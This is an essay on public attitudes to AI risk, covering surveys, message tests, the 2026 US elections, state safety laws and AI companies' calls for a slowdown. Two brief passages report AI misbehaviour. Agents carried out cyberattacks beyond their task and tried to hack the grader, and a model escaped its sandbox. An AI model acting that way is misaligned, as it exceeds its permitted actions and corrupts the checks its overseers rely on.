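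In June 2023, Guingrich and Graziano recruited 402 US residents through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They randomly assigned one group to talk to a chatbot (ChatGPT, Replika or Anima) for at least ten minutes before taking a survey, while the other group took the survey right away. Most participants disagreed with statements such as "I worry that AI will take over the world". They agreed somewhat more with positive statements about AI, but were divided about whether it should have moral rights.

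The sample probably explains more of the difference than the date does. The study dates from June 2023, and only weeks later Pew found 52% of Americans more concerned than excited about AI. The study's participants were between 18 and 65, mostly between 25 and 44, so it left out nearly all of the age group that was most worried in Pew's 2023 survey. People who take paid surveys online are also likely to be comfortable with technology, and in this study, people familiar with technology viewed AI more favourably. Still, 48% of Americans aged 30 to 49 were mainly concerned in Pew's survey, so age alone can't account for the difference.

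Differences in the questions probably explain much of the rest. A bookkeeper who expects AI to take her job but thinks a robot takeover is nonsense could tell Pew that she is more concerned than excited, then disagree with Guingrich and Graziano's statement about AI taking over the world. Their results are good evidence that extreme fear was uncommon in 2023 among people like their participants, but weak evidence that the American public as a whole was optimistic. They also can't show how common extreme fear is now.

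### What AI insiders expect

People who work on AI differ from the public in what they expect as well as how they feel. In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) compared US adults with staff at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Among staff who responded, 91% expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. More than half of these staff thought AI would be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, while 5% of US workers thought the same about their own jobs.

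A Korean summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), reports that the surveys reached 10,980 US adults and 1,334 staff in August 2026. The two groups had similar views of what AI can already do but disagreed about how fast it will improve. When the researchers put each person's answers into an economic model, the median forecast for US economic growth in 2030 was 5.4% for the public and 17.1% for the staff.

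Insiders' greater confidence in the technology does not mean that they are hopeful and outsiders are fearful. A Nobel-level discovery, for example, could be a cancer drug or a new weapon. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. Staff expect AI to do far more of their work, so they may also worry more about jobs.

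The experts in the AI Index were more clearly optimistic. 73% of them expected AI to have a positive impact on how people do their jobs, compared with 23% of the US public. For medical care, the figures were 84% and 44%. Only 39% of experts expected AI to lead to fewer jobs overall, compared with 64% of the public.

Insiders may know things that the public does not, such as how quickly unreleased models are improving. They also chose to work on AI, and many earn more if it succeeds. Anthropic's staff are not typical of the field, and those who answered may differ from colleagues who didn't. The gap still matters for safety, because a company whose staff expect rapid progress may prepare for dangers that the public considers remote. It may also take for granted changes that the public would refuse if asked.

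### What different national moods could mean for agreements

Suppose two governments negotiate a limit on the most powerful AI systems, one with a worried public and one whose public expects AI to make it richer. Slowing down would probably hurt the second government more politically, and the first might fear that the second would cheat. President Trump's argument that a slowdown would help China already depends on what Americans expect China to do.

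Low trust could make such an agreement harder to reach. Axios' *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety* (2025) reports that in Pew's 2025 survey, 60% of people had little or no trust in China to regulate AI, and 48% had little or no trust in the United States. A median of 53% trusted the European Union, which might make it a more acceptable broker.

Countries that feel differently about AI can still sign the same treaty for different reasons. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them, and the treaty recognised their right to peaceful nuclear technology. A hopeful country might similarly accept safety inspections in return for access to advanced AI. Governments can also worry about AI when their citizens do not. Begeek notes that China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, has warned of AI's systemic impact on politics and security,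 although the Chinese public had the most positive feelings in Gallup's study.

There is almost no direct evidence on whether national moods affect such negotiations. States have made too few binding agreements on AI for researchers to usefully compare public attitudes in the countries that signed with those in the countries that refused. Pew's trust figures don't answer the question either, because they measure trust in a government's ability to regulate AI, and a government that regulates well could still break a promise to another country.

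## What warnings about AI catastrophe do to the people who hear them

A warning that AI could wipe out humanity may change what a person believes, how worried they are, which policies they support and what they do, and each of these can change without the others. A nurse who reads such a warning might raise her estimate of the chance of catastrophe from 1% to 5% and never think about it again, or she might feel uneasy for a week without wanting any new law. She might also tell a pollster that she favours strict rules for AI companies, but not sign a petition or change her vote. Campaigners usually hope for action, but most experiments measure belief, which can be done with a question or two right after someone reads a text.

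Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, measured several of these outcomes separately in April 2023, when AI chatbots were still new to most people. It estimated that 70% of US adults wanted a federal agency to regulate AI as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. Only 28% worried a fair amount or more about AI in their daily lives, and 22% thought it at least moderately likely that AI would cause human extinction within 50 years. These last two groups together made up at most half of adults, so at least a fifth wanted regulation without worrying much about AI in their daily lives or thinking extinction even moderately likely.

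### Extinction headlines and present harms

Critics often argue that extinction warnings distract people from the harm AI already does. Alex Hanna and Emily Bender made this case in Scientific American in 2023, against what they called "end-of-humanity hype". If they are right, hearing a lot about extinction should make people care less about biased hiring software or deepfake pornography.

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether warnings about existential risk draw attention away from AI's present harms. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain, whom they randomly divided into four groups. One group read five headlines, each with a short lead text, about AI as a threat to humanity. A second read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, a third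 read about AI's benefits, and the control group saw no headlines. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the texts would differ in content but not tone.

Participants then rated catastrophic risks, present harms and benefits. Depending on the experiment, they judged whether AI was capable of causing each outcome, how likely it was within ten years, and how significant its impact would be. The table shows how the extinction headlines changed these ratings.

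| Rating | Study | Scale | Effect | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | under 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Impact of present harms | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
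| Likelihood of present harms | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually treat a value below 0.05 as evidence of a real effect. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted their p-values upward because they had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and three or four would pass that threshold by luck alone.

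The headlines made people more inclined to believe that AI could cause a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a step on a five-point scale. If the headlines had also distracted people from present harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen, but only one of the seven did. Participants in the second study rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower, a result that narrowly missed the threshold for statistical significance. That result deserves some weight, but the third study asked the same question and found a slight rise. The third study was also larger, and its participants rated every statement, while those in the second rated only one of each kind.

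The experiments are weaker evidence about worry than the article's wording suggests. Hoes and Gilardi write that people are much more "concerned" about present harms, and Gilardi repeats this in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, but the experiments measured beliefs about capability, likelihood and impact. As in the AP-NORC poll, participants also rated each item separately and never had to choose between them. The researchers asked some participants to sign a petition and others about their feelings and policy views, but the article's text doesn't report the results.

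Extinction warnings could still distract institutions even if they don't distract individuals. If a parliamentary committee has time for ten hearings a year, a hearing on rogue superintelligence takes the place of one on biased hiring software, even if its members care about both. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) reviews the debate and treats Hoes and Gilardi's result as evidence that the warnings don't distract individuals, but considers their effect on funding and regulators' attention an open question. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) finds the claim largely unsupported for politics too, because attention to present harms has held steady or grown while talk of extinction increased. However, attention to present harms might have grown faster without the talk of extinction.

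### Before and after a talk at Harvard

Campaigners want people to hear a stronger warning than a few headlines give. On March 11, 2026, about 180 people at Harvard University heard a much longer one. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13.

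*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compared the answers of 89 people who completed a survey both before and after the event. They estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment if companies developed it largely unimpeded, choosing from seven ranges such as 40–60%.

The average answer rose by only about six percentage points, from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 people gave the same answer both times. The median rose by a full 20-point range, from 40–60% to 60–80%, because it can only move from one range to the next, and a few people near the middle were enough to move it.

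People who said they had known little about the subject changed their answers most:

| Prior familiarity | People | Raised estimate | Unchanged | Lowered estimate | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 points |

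This is what one would expect if the arguments themselves persuaded people, since those who already knew them had less to learn. Only two of the ten experts lowered their estimates, which is too few to show that experts found the case weak. The survey also asked about familiarity only after the event, when an hour of detailed argument may have made some people realise how little they had known. Those people may also have been the ones whose minds it changed.

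The study had no control group, so it is impossible to tell how much of the change came from the arguments. Some people might have changed their answers after an hour of thinking about the question on their own. Others may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, although the survey was anonymous. Forty people answered only the first survey, and if the unconvinced were more likely to leave early or ignore the second one, the average change would look larger than it was. Soares also had an interest in the result, since he was the speaker and co-wrote both the book and the study.

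The audience was unusual too. Its average estimate before the talk was 50.5%, while AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 gave an average of 16.2% and a median of 5%. People who attend a talk with "everyone dies" in the title are probably more open to the argument than most voters, so the results can't show how the general public would react.

Before the event, 93% of respondents agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, which left little room for an increase. Afterwards, 96% agreed, and the share who strongly agreed rose from 73% to 85%. The survey had no questions about whether people felt more worried or intended to do anything.

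### Alarming articles and human-like wording

Some researchers blame public misunderstanding of AI on anthropomorphic language, which describes machines as if they were people. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested this on Americans recruited online in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* Participants answered questions before and after reading seven or eight pages of articles. One version of a text stated that nobody fully understood how language models "think and make the decisions they do", and the other that nobody fully understood "the mechanisms behind them". The researchers had 815 responses after excluding people who failed a reading test.

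The wording made little or no difference to most of the participants' views, including those on job replacement, safety testing and AI's effect on society. The experiment covered only a single session, and reading such language every day for years could have a larger effect.

A separate group of 97 people read the "Doomsday" packet, a set of published articles about catastrophic risks from AI. Afterward, they had a more negative view of AI's effect on society and less confidence that testing can make AI systems safe. The evidence was inconclusive on whether the packet changed their views about the risk of humans losing control of AI, which is much closer to the warning itself.

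The change in views about society is more reliable than the change in views about safety testing, because participants answered the same question about society before and after reading. The researchers asked different questions about safety testing before and after, so if the second set invited more doubtful answers, confidence would have seemed to fall even if the articles had persuaded no one. This doesn't affect the comparison between the two styles of wording, because both groups answered the same two sets of questions.

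Warnings may affect experts less. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people with experience in AI, most of them academic researchers. Each read one randomly assigned text: a case for concern by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, an older warning about technology by Bill Joy, a dramatic near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a WIRED article that didn't mention existential risk. Concern about catastrophic risk rose slightly after the reading, but the changes were too small to distinguish from chance.

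Field suggests that experts hold coherent worldviews that a short text cannot easily shift. The survey can't establish this, because only 87 people, about 22 per text, finished the part after the reading. With groups that small, the survey might not clearly detect the effect of even a moderately persuasive text.

The survey also found that less concerned experts tended to know less about AI safety research. Among all participants, 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or had heard only the name. The term means that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things along the way, such as staying switched on. Field infers that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity, but concern may also lead experts to read about the danger.

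### How wording changed support for a pause in 2023

Early polls on pausing AI development show how much support for a policy can depend on the wording of the question. In spring 2023, after an open letter by technology leaders had called for a pause on some AI research, YouGov asked Americans about a pause in three ways. Between 58% and 61% supported it, and 19% to 23% opposed it. Rethink Priorities then asked a more neutral question. It told respondents that "some" technology leaders had signed the letter, whereas YouGov had said more than 1,000 in one version, and it added that others disagreed. Support fell to 51%, and opposition rose slightly to 25%.

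Mentioning the other side may not explain the gap of seven to ten points, because one of YouGov's three versions also included a statement of opposition and 60% still supported a pause. The two organisations also used different samples, so part of the gap may have nothing to do with wording. In every version, at least twice as many people supported a pause as opposed it.

These figures date from a few weeks after the letter, when many respondents were probably hearing of the idea for the first time. More recent evidence suggests that wording affects how large the majority for regulation is more than whether there is one. In June 2026, the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) paired most policy options with the strongest objection to each, and found that voters still preferred required safeguards to either no regulation or a ban. The institute campaigns for AI regulation,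 but including strong objections in the questions makes it harder to get a result that favors its position.

It is less clear whether a warning can create such support. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) found that people who saw more risk in AI were more likely to support slowing it down or banning some uses. This is only a correlation, and general distrust of powerful companies could explain both views.

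### The case for talking about jobs and children

The Centre for Future Generations paper *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, written with the Seismic Foundation and Blue State and published in November 2025, argues that extinction is the wrong subject for a mass campaign. The paper starts from salience. When few voters care strongly about an issue, politicians listen mainly to lobbyists and other elites, so safety advocates need a public that will act. Three years of prominent warnings had not produced one, and the paper offers three psychological reasons:

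- **People avoid thinking about death.** A reminder of their own mortality makes people defensive, so they dismiss the message or cling to what they already believe.
- **People underestimate exponential growth.** A story in which AI improves itself faster and faster therefore feels unrealistic.
- **People engage more easily with things that relate to their own lives.** Nobody has experienced an AI takeover, but parents can easily imagine a chatbot harming their child.

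To find better messages, the researchers tested 18 short ones, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Each participant saw 15 sets of four messages and chose the most and least compelling in each set. Messages about jobs did best on average, followed by those about children. Messages about extinction came last overall, and last or second to last in most demographic groups, although they ranked fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

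This method only ranks messages against each other, so the one that finishes last could still be worth using. If messages about jobs persuaded 12 people in 100 to write to their representative, messages about extinction would finish last whether they persuaded 10 or none, but they could be worth using only in the first case. The test can't distinguish these cases because participants didn't have to do anything. People in the paper's own focus groups cared deeply about their jobs but rarely connected the danger to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain, which is a reason to doubt the winning theme too.

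The first psychological reason, that people reject reminders of death, fits poorly with the beliefs people reported in the experiments. If most people reacted this way, extinction headlines should have left belief unchanged or lowered it, but Hoes and Gilardi's participants became more willing to believe that AI could cause a catastrophe. The high concern about human survival in the September 2026 polls also suggests that people can face the subject. Avoidance may still matter later, when it is time to act. In *When Fear Backfires*, frightened participants wanted to share more threatening tweets than others did, but they wrote shorter summaries of the messages and finished sooner. That experiment dealt with threats such as the risks of new vaccines, and writing a short summary is very different from political inaction, but the results show that fear can strengthen people's intention to act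 while reducing their effort.

None of these experiments tested the second reason. The Rethink Priorities poll provides weak evidence against it, since 67% of respondents thought it at least moderately likely that AI would eventually become more intelligent than people. Many Americans had apparently accepted that idea without needing a good intuition for exponential growth.

The third reason has better support. In *The As-If Machine* (2026), University of Michigan researchers asked participants to write a story with an AI system about what their own lives would be like if a distant risk came true. This made the risk feel closer than a ready-made story did, by 0.36 standard deviations (a unit based on how widely people's answers vary) for cuts to science funding and 0.38 for attacks on satellites. Support for policies against the risk rose by 0.54 standard deviations for satellites but only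 0.16 for science funding. Making a danger feel personal can therefore increase support for policies against it, but the size of the increase depends heavily on the danger.

A future danger can also feel concrete. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes an experiment in which 1,794 people read stories about harm from AI. Every story increased concern, but stories about an identifiable victim increased it more than stories about statistics. The most compelling story, about a victim of a nerve agent designed by AI, was also the only one set in a hypothetical future. This weakens the case for talking about present harms instead of catastrophe, since campaigners could tell more specific stories about catastrophe.

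Nuclear war is an awkward precedent for the argument in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. The 1983 television film *The Day After* showed a nuclear attack on the United States, and the paper itself says the film mobilised the public. It explains that the danger was not abstract to viewers, because they had seen pictures of Hiroshima and many had lived through the bombing of cities in the Second World War. By the same reasoning, warnings about AI could become more effective as people hear about real incidents.

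Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports on focus groups in which conservative and liberal men and women reacted to messages about AI risk. The message that worked with all of them began with jobs, children and data centres, then described an OpenAI model that had escaped its "sandbox", the closed environment meant to contain it, and ended with future catastrophe. Focus groups are too small to show how the country would respond, but these suggest that a campaign can start with familiar harms and still talk about the largest ones.

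### From concern to action

There is less evidence on whether warnings lead people to act, and it supports the paper's conclusion more than its psychological explanation. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a randomised trial from March 2026 by Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements. The lab had 3,467 British adults read about different harms from AI, then measured their willingness to act. On an index where environmental harm scored 100, job losses scored 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14.

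These are index scores, so 14 doesn't mean that 14% of people were willing to act. Still, extinction came last in both this trial and the American message test, even though the two used different methods in different countries. The results are less consistent about which theme should replace it. Jobs came first in the American test, which had no environmental theme, but in Britain jobs scored little more than half as much as the environment.

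More than a quarter of the British participants then signed a real petition for AI regulation, which makes the trial more informative than a survey of intentions. However, the post gives the figure only for all participants combined, so it is unclear whether those who had read about extinction signed less often. Anger was the only emotion that predicted action. A message that frightens people without giving them anyone to be angry with may therefore get few signatures, even if it leaves them very concerned.

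The post also compares two real campaigns. PauseAI, which campaigns against extinction risk, drew about 300 people to a London march in February 2026, its largest protest so far. In the same period, a petition against a proposed data centre in a small Pennsylvania town collected more than 1,800 signatures, and the project was dropped. The comparison is uneven, because signing a petition takes much less time than joining a march. Local officials could also grant what the residents wanted, while no official in London could stop AI development worldwide.

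However, a warning may affect policy without reaching a mass audience. According to the same post, three people at ControlAI used the catastrophe argument to persuade more than 100 British parliamentarians from several parties to publicly back AI safety measures.

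## Did public fear slow AI down? American politics in 2026

Most Americans who dislike AI will never march against it. The forum essay *Public anti-AI sentiment can be useful* argues that their dislike could still slow unsafe AI development in three ways.

Public hostility toward AI can encourage people to speak out. An engineer who leaks evidence of a danger risks her career, and she is more likely to take that risk if she expects the public to side with her. The essay compares such engineers to the journalists who attacked American business trusts at the start of the 20th century. Those journalists knew resentful readers would buy their papers, and their articles increased the resentment, which made it easier for President Theodore Roosevelt to act against the trusts.

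Companies also make commitments to appease the public. The essay's example is the oil company BP, which rebranded itself as "Beyond Petroleum". Such promises may be mostly empty, but activists, investors and regulators can use them against a company that breaks them.

Finally, city councils, state prosecutors and legislators can each put small obstacles in the way of an unpopular industry, as San Francisco and Boston did when they banned facial recognition. Even when a measure fails, companies learn that the next one might pass, so they may spend more on safety, or at least on public relations.

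The essay claims that public opinion is better at stopping things than at starting them. It cites the public backlash that defeated President Trump's attempt to repeal Obamacare and the long opposition that ended the Keystone XL pipeline. If this is right, public opinion should help advocates of caution about AI more than advocates of acceleration. The essay argues that the main obstacle is AI's low priority for the public, and recommends talking about jobs, surveillance and automated decisions.

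It also concedes that the strategy could backfire. Companies might only pretend to care about safety or hide their work, legislators might pass badly designed laws, and the industry might turn fear of AI into fear of Chinese AI. The essay leaves open which narratives would do more good than harm. One commenter objects that ill-informed attacks on AI, especially on AI art, have annoyed some people into wanting faster progress.

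### Data centres

Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* counts at least 75 data centre projects, worth about $130 billion, that local opposition blocked or delayed between January and March. This roughly matched the total for all of 2025. A project delayed by two months may count as much as one that was abandoned. According to Fortune, the number of active opposition groups rose from 396 to 833 over the same three months. Members of both parties proposed temporary statewide bans in 14 states, and Maine came within one House vote of becoming the first state to ban data centres.

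On November 3, voters in ten states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centres. Opponents of development won 40 of them, according to *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026). Ohio had 21 of the measures. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) lists four Ohio communities that banned data centres using more than 25 megawatts and five that banned all data centres.

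These 41 places are not a fair sample of the country, because measures are most likely to reach the ballot where opponents have already organised. But opposition extends beyond them. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that large majorities of voters opposed building data centres in their own community, and in an October poll 71% of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on new ones.

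Public opinion clearly caused the ballot results, since voters decided them directly, but fear of catastrophe seems to have had little to do with them. Trapnell lists worries about water and electricity use, land use, noise, and pressure on local grids. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) describes anger over utility costs and pollution. In *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026), a community organiser in Texas says rural voters resented officials who closed schools for lack of money while giving billions to data centres.

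It is less clear that the opposition made AI safer. A developer turned away by one Ohio town can try the next county, and Elon Musk responded to the election by saying that data centres in space were looking appealing. Local refusals would slow AI as a whole only if there were enough of them to make computing power scarce, which is at least possible. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs warning that short-term moratoriums could affect about 45% of planned growth in US data centre capacity.

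Even a real shortage of computing power would not change how safe existing models are. Companies would have more time before they could train much larger ones, but no new reason to use that time for safety. They might even cut safety research, which needs some of the same chips.

### The November elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins. Pollsters disagree about how much AI contributed. Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal, told a Newsweek panel that AI came last among the issues that drove people's votes, at 1%. But *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) cites an NBC exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor.

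Both figures can be accurate. Polls before the election had shown that far fewer people pick AI when they have to choose among several issues, as Cygnal's respondents apparently did. The NBC figure also combines AI with data centres, so a voter angry about her electricity bill would count towards the 56%. Hashim concludes that AI did not decide people's votes outside certain local races and ballot measures.

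Voters gave AI low priority, but they were not indifferent to it. When Cygnal asked which industries the Democrats should crack down on, respondents put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, said on the same panel that the voters he heard from felt the world was moving faster and slipping out of their control, and that they weren't angry about any one thing AI was doing.

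Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) rated the records of 13 of the 15 House Republicans then known to have lost as favourable to AI. This doesn't show that their records contributed to their defeat. Republicans lost all over the country, and if most Republicans in competitive seats had favourable records, most of the losers would have them too. A better test would compare the losers with Republicans who kept their seats in equally close districts.

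Campaign money produced equally ambiguous results. Two networks of super PACs, groups that can spend unlimited sums on elections, dominated the fight:

- **Leading the Future** wants light regulation and one national rulebook that overrides state laws. Its main donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.
- **Public First** wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic.

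The industry side lost the competitive general election race on which it spent the most. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that groups linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting the Republican senator Darline Graham. She lost to an opponent who called her "Data Center Darline." Smaller groups that Gage classes as AI populists targeted 11 candidates, all of whom lost.

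By Gage's count, the safety and populist groups spent $44.4 million and pro-industry groups $27.9 million, so the results are weak evidence that an angry public defeated a richer opponent. The safety side lost the most expensive contest, a Democratic primary in New York. Public First spent about $15 million there on Alex Bores, a co-author of the state's AI safety law, against more than $8.1 million from Leading the Future. Bores came second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. In November, most Republicans whom either network supported lost, which suggests that the national swing mattered more than either side's money.

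The election may still lead to a safety law. Hashim expects the new Congress to pass tough safety standards and mandatory testing of the most powerful models in early 2027, partly because members will be less afraid of the industry's money. If that happens, voters who were mainly thinking about prices and corruption will have made the bill's passage possible. It would still need President Trump's signature.

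### State laws and the president

States acted before Congress did. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) describes three laws aimed at the largest AI developers. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. New York's takes effect on January 1, 2027 and requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. Illinois has a similar law, and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) describes it as the first to require annual independent audits, starting in 2028.

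These laws deal with dangerous AI systems much more directly than a ban on a building does. They are also a partial exception to the forum essay's claim that public opinion mainly stops things, because each creates new duties. But it is hard to say how much public opinion contributed to them. National concern about AI had been high and nearly flat since 2023, and very few voters ranked it as their top issue, so a sudden rise in fear can't explain the laws' timing. Legislators such as Bores had to take the initiative, and a worried public probably made it safer for their colleagues to vote yes.

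The laws' effect on safety will depend on enforcement and on what companies put in their frameworks. New York's maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, which is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company the law covers. An audit or an incident report could hurt a company more than the fine by reducing trust in it. The industry evidently takes state laws seriously, since overriding them is one of Leading the Future's main aims. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, takes nearly the opposite position. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes him saying that a federal law should be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling", with states free to go further in most areas.

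President Trump's statements changed several times during the autumn:

| Date (2026) | What Trump said or did | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| September 14 | Called fears that AI will destroy humanity a "hoax" | Associated Press |
| October 4 | Announced an AI task force, the "Super Intelligence Force" | Washington Examiner |
| Early November | Said he didn't mind guardrails if they did not leave the US far behind China | Reuters |
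| November 19 | Told foreign leaders that the US opposes "any form of robust regulation" | Bloomberg |

The move from "hoax" to task force took under three weeks and came before the election. Polls may have influenced it, but so may the industry's prominent warnings in September, and the order of events doesn't show how much each mattered. Hashim predicted that defeat would make Trump more willing to sign a strong AI law. Trump's statement of November 19, two weeks after the defeat, gives little sign of that so far.

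### The companies' calls for a slowdown

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. They warned that AI might soon improve faster than anyone could understand or control, and that competition discouraged any company or country from slowing down alone. In September an Anthropic employee quit over safety concerns. Days later, on September 12, Amodei called for a slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). According to Gibson's *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (2026), leaders of some other large AI companies also called for one.

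Amodei gave two reasons, both about AI itself rather than public opinion. The first was recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI, which he said had been drastically speeding up progress since about the summer. The second was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system grading them. They did little damage, but Amodei feared that a similar swarm could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months.

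People don't always state all their reasons, but the timing supports Amodei's account. Public concern had already reached roughly its present level in 2023, when majorities also told pollsters they supported a pause. Amodei writes that slowing down made little sense then, because researchers couldn't learn much about the dangers from such weak models. Between 2023 and 2026, the technology changed far more than public concern did.

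Public opinion may still have made it easier for employees to speak out. As the forum essay suggests, an employee who signs a statement can expect some sympathy in a country where most people think AI is moving too fast. But more than a thousand colleagues also signed, which probably protected each signatory more than public sympathy did. People in the industry also influence public opinion. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, told Newsweek's panel that warnings from AI executives had reinforced the public's anxieties.

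On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his explanation that the company wanted to reduce the risk of misalignment and better protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Someone who steals the weights can run the model without its maker's safeguards. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (ABC News, 2026) reports that he also said it would last longer if safety progress by January was unsatisfactory.

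Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making later models more capable. More than 100 employees are moving to safety work, Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*. These steps go beyond the lip service that the forum essay expects from companies, because they take time and staff. Investors did not seem to mind. Anthropic's shares, first listed less than two weeks earlier, rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, though a single day's price can move for many reasons.

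Amodei describes outside pressure that resembles the essay's second mechanism but involves far fewer people. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he writes that many recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies become much more interested in the practice after a few recruits do so. If he is right, the opinions of a few thousand sought-after engineers may affect companies more than those of millions of voters.

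Forecasters have estimated how long these measures would delay AI development. Lifland (2026) uses a model built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. Gould and Bostock (2026) use the same group's model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* to estimate the delay to superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more capable than people.

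| Measure | Milestone | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week pretraining delay | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60–90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |
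| 60–90-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 3.5–5 months | Lifland |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |

A six-week delay shrinks to two or three days because Anthropic's research continues in the meantime. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the resulting delay. His figures are medians with wide uncertainty, and the two sets of estimates don't independently confirm each other because they share a model. The figures for waiting periods assume that companies maintain them throughout the period of rapid progress, but Anthropic has adopted its 14-day wait only as an experiment.

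Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger. None of the measures in the table is estimated to delay AI by nearly that long. However, the estimates cover only time, and a short delay could still make AI safer if Anthropic uses it well. Six weeks spent making the weights harder to steal would reduce the risk of theft even if dangerous capabilities arrived no later than they otherwise would have.

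### The fear of falling behind China

The main argument against slowing down also appeals to fear. According to Gage, Leading the Future believes that regulation helps China. Amodei supports regulation but rejects a complete pause, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

Amodei says that American companies' models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If the United States alone slowed down for the year or two that he thinks would help, it could lose its whole lead. A slowdown would therefore need other measures too. Amodei's September plan includes an attempt at coordination with China, and his November essay supports continued export controls.

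Lifland assumes the same short lead but would go further and pause AI research as soon as possible. He thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, which the United States could not manage alone, so an agreement with China is probably necessary. The pause would be partly to show China that the United States is serious, and he would resume research only if negotiations failed. The disagreement is largely about how China would react. An American pause could make a deal more likely if Chinese leaders also fear losing control of AI, but it would help them catch up if they mainly want to win.

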